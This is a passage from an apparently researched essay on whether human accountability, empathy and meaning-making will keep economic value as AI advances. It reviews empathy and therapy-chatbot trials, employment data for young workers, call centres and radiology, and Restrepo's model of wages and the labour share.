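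The airline had to answer for the advice although no employee had given it, and nobody asked whether an employee would have done better. People generally have to answer for something because rules or customs attach the consequences to their position. A ship's captain answers for a collision that happened while she slept, and in some countries a minister resigns over a mistake by an official he has never met. A test of skill therefore could not show that a machine is unfit for such a role, or that a person is fit for it.

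The law could provide accountability for a machine's decisions, even though a machine has no career to lose and doesn't mind prison. Fear of punishment does make people careful, but a company can't go to prison either, and the law has found ways to make companies pay. A legislature that wanted to let software approve loans or read scans alone could require its owner to carry insurance. Keeping a human in the role is a choice about rules, so accountability, as a part of judgment, belongs with the entitlement-based plans.

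Holding the role doesn't guarantee influence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in a badly designed version of it a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, and the safety driver, who was there to take over if the software failed, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been watching her phone, but she had no say in how the car was built or tested.

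A doctor whose job is to sign 400 AI diagnoses a day would be in much the same position. She could be sued over any of them but would not have time to read them. Her signature would give her some influence only if the rules also gave her time to examine each case and the right to refuse to sign. Laws requiring human review would have to guarantee both.

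## Do empathy, presence and meaning need a human?

A patient who learns that she has cancer may be grateful that her doctor chose his words well, and also that a person said them to her. A machine that finds better words improves on the doctor only in the first respect. Researchers can study the two separately by hiding who wrote each message when they compare quality, and by changing only the stated author of a message when they test how much the source matters.

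### Kind words with the names removed

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht wrote ten short accounts of happy or painful experiences and collected replies from ChatGPT and from people. The human replies came from the most compassionate writers in a small pool of volunteers and from trained responders at a Toronto crisis line. Across four experiments, 556 participants compared the replies.

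ChatGPT averaged 4.08 out of 5 for compassion, against 3.47 for the crisis responders. When the researchers revealed who had written what, ChatGPT still led, but by less than half as much.

The study's design somewhat favored the machine. Crisis responders train to talk to frightened callers by phone, but here they wrote to imaginary people. The judges were also onlookers who didn't need comfort themselves.

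*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviews eight studies that measured empathy, in which the AI's replies generally matched or beat the doctors'. In the study with the largest gap, clinicians rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with under 5 percent of the doctors'. But those doctors were answering strangers on an internet forum, where people tend to be less warm.

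In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people rate the emotional support they received from an AI or a human stranger. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and chose which partner they wanted to discuss it with. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for five minutes of text chat. Among people who chose the AI, those who got it rated the conversation much higher than those who got a human. Among people who chose a human, ratings were mostly about the same for either partner. By an automated measure, the AI was equally empathetic towards both groups, so the difference probably came from what people wanted.

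So machines comfort people at least as well as strangers do in short written exchanges. The experiments don't cover the comfort of having a friend sit with you all night in a hospital, hardly speaking.

### Do patients get better?

Therapy trials measure symptoms as well as impressions. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 American adults with depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use a chatbot called Therabot, and the rest went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent from the start of the trial. Some would have improved anyway, but users improved more than people on the waiting list. Users also rated their bond with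 Therabot about as highly as patients in ordinary therapy rate their bond with a therapist.

The trial tested a chatbot supervised by staff, who had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the AI group improved by about two points more than either of the others. Group therapy did no better against anxiety than waiting did, so the AI's advantage over it is weak evidence against the need for human presence. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, the AI platform also had a human support team on call day and night.

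A smaller trial suggests that designing a chatbot for therapy may matter little. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, gave some of their 147 participants a purpose-built therapy app, told others to talk to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever bothered them, and gave the rest no treatment. After three weeks, both chatbots had lowered scores on one of two depression scales compared with no treatment, and neither was clearly more effective than the other.

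Only one of these trials varied who wrote the feedback separately from who patients were told had written it. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) gave Swedish adults a nine-week online course in cognitive behavioural therapy. Some received written feedback from a human therapist and others from an AI, whose messages a psychologist checked and never needed to change. The researchers told half the patients in each condition the truth about the source and misled the other half, which made four groups. The patients had agreed beforehand that they might be deceived. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was on a waiting list.

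Before the course, 74 percent of those screened thought human feedback would be more credible. Yet neither the real source nor the stated one had a detectable effect on patients' anxiety or on their bond with whoever wrote to them. On a 68-point scale, patients with AI feedback ended 1.15 points more anxious than those with human feedback (95 percent confidence interval, 3.62 points less to 5.91 points more). The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI "non-inferior" only if the whole interval lay below 3.32, so the trial didn't establish that it was as good.

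The trial also stopped with 263 of a planned 480 patients, and many of those who had supposedly heard from a human suspected otherwise. More importantly, patients who received feedback did no better than patients who took the course alone. If the therapists' messages added nothing, an AI that equals them has not replaced anything of value. A fairer test would compare AI with a form of human care that has been shown to help.

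We can learn little about rare disasters from these trials. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial with 106 users would have about a 90% chance of including no such case. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* points out that chatbot studies often exclude severe and high-risk patients, and that chatbots may go along with delusions or thoughts of self-harm. The evidence for needing a human is therefore much stronger for a psychiatric nurse on a locked ward than for a counsellor who helps students with mild anxiety.

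### The same words, valued less

The human premium is the extra money people will pay, or the extra value they see, because a person did the work. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) isolated it in nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies to participants' emotional situations, but the researchers attributed some to a human. People found those replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The premium was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which makes sense if people think a machine can't mean what it says.

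According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot's was available at once. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) found a preference for humans even among people who thought the machine's empathy was better.

But Shi and colleagues found that between 63 and 76 percent of participants chose the AI over a human. They suggest that people feared a stranger's judgment more in a conversation than in the single exchange Wenger's team had offered. In a separate study, they asked about talking to "a human" without saying it would be a stranger, and 82 percent said they would choose a human for personal matters. The premium may apply mainly to people we know or who have some reason to care about us.

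Labels also affect how people judge art. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people liked a painting less, and found it less beautiful and profound, after learning that AI had made it. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used real money and found no such premium. Participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while an AI designed competing games alone from a single prompt. Other participants then bid to play the games. The AI's games fetched 47 cents on average, against 37 cents for the amateurs', and in a later round they also beat games by professionals in creative industries. Buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed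 them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. That 0.8-cent difference could easily be chance.

This is the best evidence on price, but participants played a falling-blocks game for a minute, and few people play such games to feel close to the designer. The label crediting a human also said that the designer had "worked with an AI", which may have weakened the effect. Rubin's team found that people valued a human's reply less if they merely suspected that AI had helped. A better test would use something people value partly for its maker, such as a hand-knitted blanket from a named knitter.

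### Will the premium last?

The preference for a human partner seems to weaken with habit. In a month-long study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The table shows how many would choose each kind of partner for personal matters, with the option to choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
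|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Familiarity with the software alone can't explain the shift, because the preferences of people who kept to non-personal topics hardly changed. After 28 days a large majority still wanted a human, and the study recorded what people said they would do rather than whom they actually called. But ten percentage points in a month is a lot, and nobody knows where the shift would level off.

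There is less evidence about age. The premium may fade as people who grew up with chatbots replace those who didn't, but older people also turn to machines. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) surveyed people in Guangzhou and found that those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. Among users, those who depended on it more were lonelier. A single survey can't establish causes, and only repeated surveys could show whether each generation values human company less than the one before.

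The premium is also at risk when buyers can't check who made something. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed a 2024 online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell 24 human-made pictures from 26 AI ones. The median score was 60 percent. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time. Even among those who most disliked AI art, 47 percent picked an AI picture as their favourite, and many of them believed a person had made it. Participants may have enjoyed pictures more when they thought a person had made them, or taken their enjoyment as a sign of a human artist.

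Suppose buyers would pay $10 for a drawing by a person and $6 for one by a machine, but can't tell which is which. If half the drawings on sale are human, a sensible buyer offers $8. If one in ten is human, she offers $6.40. Human artists have then lost nearly all of their $4 premium, even though buyers value human work as much as before.

People can tell that a human is involved more reliably by being there than by reading a label. An audience can see that the cellist on stage is playing, and a widow knows that her sister came to the funeral. Work that people do in front of one another should therefore keep its premium longer than work delivered through a screen.

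People can still put a premium on human performance after machines surpass it, as they do in chess. In 2024, 27 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Ding Liren and the 18-year-old Gukesh Dommaraju played for the world title and a share of $2.5 million, although free software on a phone could have beaten both. Engines have their own championship, but far fewer people watch it. Spectators want to see two people under pressure, which a machine's better moves don't provide. Organisers search players for hidden devices to keep the contest between humans.

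Most purchases are less like watching chess. Airline passengers want to reach their destination, not to see how the pilot handles pressure. Where people want the result and a human is just the usual way of getting it, the chess example gives little reason to think they will keep choosing a human.

### Ranking what matters

Vaughn Tan uses "making meaning" in a narrow sense, to mean deciding that something is worth pursuing. Language models produce answers to such questions, and people think well of those answers. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans compare GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas with that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how persuasive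 readers found the advice, and readers could be wrong.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no", so reversing the wording of a question could reverse the advice. A model might tell a woman not to report her brother's fraud, then tell her not to keep quiet when she asked about that instead. The researchers found no such bias in people, and traced the models' bias to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

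A model with this flaw is repeating values from human writing and its developer's training, and not very steadily, rather than deciding what matters. But borrowing alone can't disqualify it, since people get most of their values from parents, teachers and friends. A better test is whether someone can keep to a ranking when the wording changes, and can also give up a value they were taught because they have found a reason against it, as the opponents of segregation did in Tan's example.

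Later models may well become steady. It is harder to establish whether they can reject what they were taught, because a developer would probably treat such a rejection as a fault and retrain the model. People may therefore keep the role of deciding what is worthwhile only because they insist on keeping it.

Businesses often don't need a product's maker to decide what is worth having. In the games experiment, the researchers had already decided that when they told the AI to make each game more creative, engaging and fun. The AI only had to predict what players would enjoy, and buyers paid more for its games than for games made by people.

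Someone can still truthfully say that only humans can give her life meaning. A grandmother may live for her grandson's visits, and no robot can be her grandson. This advantage is about as secure as any that humans have. It gives the two of them some leverage over each other, but neither can use it to bargain with an employer or a finance ministry. If families across a country stopped visiting one another, people would be miserable, but a government that drew its revenue from automated factories could still fund its spending.

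### When machines seem more human

Emotionally capable machines could also affect how people see one another. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) showed 195 people a video of the same humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. They were then somewhat more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing factory meals with shakes or housing staff in tiny capsules. They averaged 3.04 on a seven-point scale of support, compared with 2.64 for those who saw parkour.

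According to Kim and McGill, this happens because people start to count a robot with apparent feelings as the same kind of thing as a person. They still think it has less of a mind than a human, so including it lowers their view of humans in general. It's a bit like judging politicians more harshly after reading about a corrupt one.

The effect reversed in a second study, with 451 people, when the robot was plainly unlike a person. After the ordinary description, people dehumanised others more if the robot danced than if it did parkour (3.32 against 2.99 on a seven-point scale). When the description added that the robot could see in infrared and X-rays, people dehumanised others less if it danced (2.83 against 3.16), because they now contrasted the robot with humans. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) therefore advises companies to emphasise what is not human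 about their machines, and to remind customers when they are dealing with a real person.

These shifts are small, and the participants answered soon after a short video or description. Nobody has shown that years of talking to a sympathetic chatbot make people crueller. The results are compatible with Santoro and Monin's finding that reading about AI makes people treat humour, morality and love as more essential to being human, because someone can consider love essential to being human and still see less of it in the warehouse worker who packs her parcels.

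A campaign that bases people's recognised status on their emotional warmth ties that status to the quality chatbot companies are working hardest to imitate. Kim and McGill's results suggest that machines' imitation of warmth, more than their superhuman power, makes other people seem less human.

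## What has happened to jobs built on these skills?

A machine can match people in blind tests of a skill without taking anyone's job, because employers also weigh cost, habit, the law and the trouble of reorganising an office. So we need employment records to find out whether human abilities have protected work. Loaiza and Rigobon found growth in jobs high in their five capabilities, but most of it came before ChatGPT. Researchers now have later figures for freelancers, young office workers, call-centre staff and others.

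### Freelance writers, illustrators and translators

Freelance work is easy to hand to a machine because a client who wants one logo or one product description can try an AI system right away, without firing anyone.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compares freelance writers and editors on Upwork with freelancers whose work ChatGPT affected less, to separate its effect from a general fall in demand. After ChatGPT appeared, the writers and editors got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. Designers' and illustrators' earnings fell more, by about 9 percent, after image generators arrived in 2022. An excellent record did not protect freelancers, which is evidence against the idea that AI will take only mediocre work.

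Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job advertisements on a large freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing had fallen by about 30 percent relative to work less exposed to AI. Advertisements for image-making fell by about 17 percent after the image generators came out.

Neither study can show where the work went. A client who stopped advertising jobs may have used a chatbot or had an employee do the work with one. The comparison also fails if clients who buy writing had other reasons to cut back, such as the end of the pandemic boom in online business.

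Translators have faced capable software for longer. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey and Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets with different levels of Google Translate use. They estimate that the country would have had about 28,000 more translation jobs by 2023 without Google Translate. The number of translators still grew over the period, so total employment alone doesn't reveal the effect.

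### Fewer openings for young Americans

The most detailed evidence on employees comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones. Employment in the same exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent among workers aged 35 to 49, so the decline among young workers is hard to explain by anything that would hurt a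 whole occupation, such as falling demand for what it produces.

At about the same time, interest rates began to rise (in March 2022), remote work spread, and the pandemic disrupted education. The researchers adjusted for each change by comparing occupations that were similar in that respect. The table shows how far young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

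| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and education may explain half. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap could be due to chance. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach.

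The gap appears both in jobs that people can do remotely and in jobs that they can't, such as bank teller and receptionist. If offshoring alone explained the gap, it should appear mainly in the remote jobs.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 in a large census survey, though the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT, but the decline has since gone well beyond reversing the boom. The researchers call their findings descriptive, not causal.

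These results offer some support for a capacity-based plan. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly used the chatbot Claude to do tasks for them, but not where they mostly used it for help with their own work. Jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice, grew faster for experienced workers. Perhaps these workers have judgment that employers still can't get from software.

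She may also have kept her job because she had already been hired. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures fell among young workers, by at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. A firm that would not hire her today may still prefer to wait for her to retire. If her judgment did protect her, she acquired it in the kind of junior job that firms now fill less often.

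*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, November 2026) suggests that AI may be affecting the American labour market through slow hiring rather than unemployment. Slow hiring is easy to miss in national figures. Monthly figures also vary a lot. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) reports that professional and business services supplied about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs the economy added in October. That sector includes lawyers and consultants, but also cleaners and temporary staff.

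### France and Canada

A French study, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), found a similar pattern in permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. It also shows how misleading hiring figures can be on their own. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3 percent since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations, compared with 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The difference was smaller for older workers.

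But fewer young people were leaving, too. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, departures fell by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. With these changes, a highly exposed occupation that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would hire 72 and lose 77. It would shrink by five people a year, rather than the 28 implied by the fall in hiring alone, but it would still be much harder to enter.

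These figures don't show which change came first. Firms may have needed fewer recruits because staff stayed, or staff may have stayed because other firms had stopped recruiting. Banque de France's *Generative AI* also reports that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

For the French ranking of occupations, researchers had a language model rate how well AI could do each job's tasks. The model counted both human interaction and physical presence as obstacles. Translators, interpreters and journalists ranked among the most exposed. Hiring held up better in jobs with more of those obstacles, as a supporter of capacity-based plans would predict. But the score combines the two obstacles, so it can't separate the effect of a nurse's kindness from that of her ability to change a dressing.

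Statistics Canada was more sceptical, finding that young Canadians may be struggling to get jobs for reasons other than AI, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics reports that the same study found youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This is evidence against AI being the main cause of the general decline, but AI could still have made things worse in the exposed jobs. In France, after all, hiring fell in both groups.

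It may be too early to see AI's full effect on jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), says that existing studies cannot determine the total effect because little time has passed and firms' adoption remains modest. Genre and Parpais report that two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions such as administration. Those firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

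### Call centres and the Philippine exception

Call-centre staff calm angry customers and work out what confused ones want, two of the social skills on most lists. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and all eight were in the last two years.

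A worldwide count avoids one problem with national studies, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila disappears from American figures but not from the global total. Revelio Labs also compared call centres in middle-income countries with other office work there. Both grew together before ChatGPT, but afterwards call centres stalled or declined while the other work kept growing. A general slump can't explain that difference, but better websites and phone menus might, since they also let customers get help without speaking to an agent. Revelio builds its figures largely from online professional profiles, which many call-centre workers may not keep up to date.

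In the same middle-income countries, only about one in nine of the workers who changed jobs moved into better-paid office work such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, where they still used their social skills but usually for less pay.

The Philippines seems to contradict all this. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that call-centre employment there nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Economists say that when a service gets cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that total employment rises. They also say AI may make it easier to buy the service from abroad. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington as saying that countries can trade labour more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly".

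Both sets of figures may be right, because the Philippines can take work from richer countries while the world total falls. Growth there also appears to have slowed. Doubling in nine years requires growth of about 8 percent a year, but The Straits Times reports that the industry association's figure for 2025 was about 60,000 extra workers, or roughly 3 percent. Filipino workers are gaining for now because they are cheaper than Americans, but a machine could become cheaper than both.

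### Nurses, therapists, teachers and managers

Work that involves caring for people has held up well. Revelio Labs' *Employment* lists health care and social assistance among the sectors that contributed most to American job growth in September 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 17 percent for mental health counsellors and 5 percent for registered nurses from 2024 to 2034, compared with about 3 percent for all occupations. The bureau also expects management jobs to grow faster than average. It expects about 2 percent fewer primary school teachers, largely because there will be fewer children.

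The projection for teachers shows why these figures are poor evidence about AI. The number of teachers follows the number of pupils, not how patient or inspiring teachers are, just as the number of nurses follows the number of old and sick people. Nurses, therapists and schoolteachers also usually need a licence, and much of nursing is physical work, which robots still do poorly. A country with an ageing population would hire nurses even if chatbots were far better at comforting patients.

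Therapy is a better test because people can do it through a screen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that marriage and family therapists, lawyers and sales managers have relatively low AI exposure for jobs that people can do remotely, which they attribute to the human interaction involved. But the main exposure scores came from GPT-4 and predate most of the trials in which patients felt better after talking to a chatbot. If demand for human therapists weakens, it should weaken first among clients who have mild problems and pay for themselves, and the drop could go unnoticed in national totals for years.

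### Radiology since Hinton's prediction

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Software became very good at reading particular kinds of images, but demand for radiologists grew. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015.

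Part of the explanation is that, besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients, supervise scans and teach. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading images. Also, for years most of the software looked for one condition at a time, so a hospital that bought a tool for spotting strokes still needed someone to look for tumours.

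Growing demand can also offset the labor that software saves. Suppose that software halves the time radiologists spend reading images, which frees 18 percent of their working hours. If the number of scans grows by 5 percent a year, and their other work grows with it, the hospital will need its original number of radiologists again after about four years. Some of that growth may come from doctors ordering more scans because they are cheaper and faster. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How different uses of AI shape labor demand*, found that sales and employment rose at French firms after they adopted AI between 2017 and 2020, even in occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable. Those firms may have taken some of that growth from rivals, and AI could do much less then than it can now.

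Growing demand helps preserve jobs only as long as people do part of the work. If software did everything a radiologist does, doubling the number of scans would double the use of software but create no extra work for radiologists.

The rules also keep radiologists in their jobs. Most approved tools assist a doctor who signs the report, and a hospital that relied on software alone would have to find an insurer willing to cover the software's mistakes. To that extent radiology is a reserved role, one that the law or an institution requires a human to hold. But the rules can change, and in 2022 the company Oxipit won European approval for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

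Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Swedish breast-screening trial showed that AI can save radiologists time. Sweden is short of radiologists and can use them elsewhere, but a country with enough of them might train fewer.

Jobs can survive automation for decades before they decline, as bank tellers' jobs did. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines cut the number of tellers in a typical American city branch from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Total teller employment held up, and for years economists cited it as proof that automation need not destroy jobs. But the number of tellers fell by roughly a third between 2010 and 2023, as customers moved to online banking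 and stopped visiting branches.

### How much present employment can prove

Radiologists are still employed, so a job does not necessarily disappear as soon as software passes a test. This gives much less support to a plan for the next forty years, because the things that protected radiologists can all change, and none depends on an ability that machines will never acquire. Software can learn the rest of the job, demand can stop growing, and a legislature can stop requiring a radiologist's signature.

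Job losses in one occupation are also limited evidence that people have lost their economic value when a country has plenty of other work. A young copywriter who can't find work may retrain as a nurse, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the American economy.

Employment would be good evidence for a capacity-based plan if people kept their jobs where a machine was as good, cheaper and legally allowed to do the work. Freelance writing and illustration come closest to meeting those conditions because the jobs are small, need no licence and carry little liability. Demand for this work fell within months, while AI was still much weaker than it is now. It fell far from completely, so some clients still wanted a person, or at least did not yet trust the software. But nurses' jobs have held up better than freelance illustrators' jobs, although illustrators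 should have been among the safest workers if creativity alone protected jobs.

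## If some skill stays human, does it bring income and influence?

Some work may stay human indefinitely because machines never learn it, customers want a person, or people do it more cheaply. Those who expect these workers to do well usually cite comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

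Suppose a worker can write one report or two lesson plans in an hour, and a machine can write 60 reports or 30 lesson plans. The machine is much faster at both, but a lesson plan takes it as long as two reports, while a lesson plan takes the worker only half as long as a report. If she writes two lesson plans and trades each for one of the machine's reports, she ends the hour with two reports instead of the one she could have written herself. The machine's owner gives up one report for each lesson plan instead of two, so both gain.

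The same figures limit what she can earn. The machine could write her two lesson plans in four minutes, so if an hour of machine time costs $3, nobody will pay her more than 20 cents an hour. That is better than the 5 cents she would make by writing reports. Comparative advantage guarantees that she has something to sell, but not that the price will cover her rent or that anyone will ask her opinion.

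Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage over engines in some kinds of hauling. Even so, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, because the work most of them could do was worth less than what it cost to keep them. People, unlike horses, can own land and vote, but neither protection comes from comparative advantage.

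Even a good wage can be a small share of total income. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, points out that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, but the rest of the world together earns far more than they do. If machines greatly outnumber people, the machines' owners will likewise earn far more in total than workers do.

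### Why wages stop growing with the economy

Restrepo's model generalizes the four minutes of machine time by defining α as the computing power needed to replace a unit of human work. He assumes that every α eventually becomes finite and that the economy's total computing power, Q, grows without limit.

Restrepo then sorts work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary, by what happens if its quantity stays fixed. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science, policing and national defence. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests this kind includes arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics, though he says the boundary will depend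 on what future people want.

Machines end up doing bottleneck work because human labor there eventually becomes more expensive than replacing it. Suppose only people repaired power lines, while machines did everything else. Computing power keeps doubling but the number of repairers doesn't, so repairs hold back the whole economy and the price of an hour's repair work rises. Once it exceeds the cost of the computing power that could replace a repairer, firms switch. The same happens to every other bottleneck, because the cost of replacing the human work is limited and the price of that work can rise past any limit.

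Ricardo's theory seems to suggest that people and machines should each specialise, but Restrepo argues that this result is consistent with it, because even in Ricardo's original example only one of the two countries has to specialise. A large country can make both goods, and its costs then set the price. Likewise, once there are enough machines to write lesson plans as well as reports, the worker's hour is worth exactly the four minutes of machine time it saves.

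If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where H is all human work, measured by the computing power needed to replace it, and A is the output from one more unit of computing power. People and machines now add to each other's output and no longer multiply it. When a farm labourer gets a tractor, she produces more in an hour. When a firm in Restrepo's AGI economy installs another data centre, the data centre produces more, but she produces the same as before. Her wage settles at A times the computing power that would replace her.

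This cap also applies to supplementary work. Potters might keep their jobs because there are so many of them that pots are too cheap to justify using machines. If the price of pots rose enough, machines would start making them. People therefore keep this kind of work only while it pays less than a machine would cost. That cost could be high, since replacing an excellent therapist might take an enormous amount of computing power, but the therapist's wage still wouldn't grow with the economy.

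### A worked limit on the labour share

Once machines can do all bottleneck work, the labour share can't exceed

H / (Q + H)

which is people's share of all the computing power in the economy, counting their own. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people come to 8 × 10²⁵. The limit then falls as the machines multiply:

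| Machines' total operations per second | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|
| 10²² | over 99.9% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| 8 × 10²⁶ | 9% |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | 1% |

The top row is roughly the world's AI computing power in 2025, as estimated in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025). From there, it would take about 13 doublings to reach a limit of one half and about 20 to reach 1 percent.

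These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. At 10¹⁸ operations per brain, every figure in the left-hand column except the first would have to be a hundred times larger to give the same limit. A machine also doesn't have to copy a whole brain to replace a worker. A pocket calculator does long division with a tiny fraction of the operations a clerk's brain uses. If AI could do most jobs with so little computation, the labour share would collapse much sooner.

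Pay can rise even if workers' share of income collapses. If workers get 60 percent of an economy of size 100, they earn 60. If the economy grows to 10,000 and their share falls to 1 percent, they earn 100. A milder version of this has already happened. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the falling labour share contributed 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

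Restrepo argues that average wages must end up at least as high as before AGI. A representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them into it would increase total output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them.

The argument has several gaps. It concerns workers as a group, so translators could lose everything while plumbers gain. The zone also needs land and energy, and the AGI economy may outbid it for both. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, but someone who pays rent and collects none could still be worse off. He also compares the AGI economy with one in which no computers do human work. In *Discussion*, a response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that workers might not gain from moving to full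 automation from today's partly automated economy.

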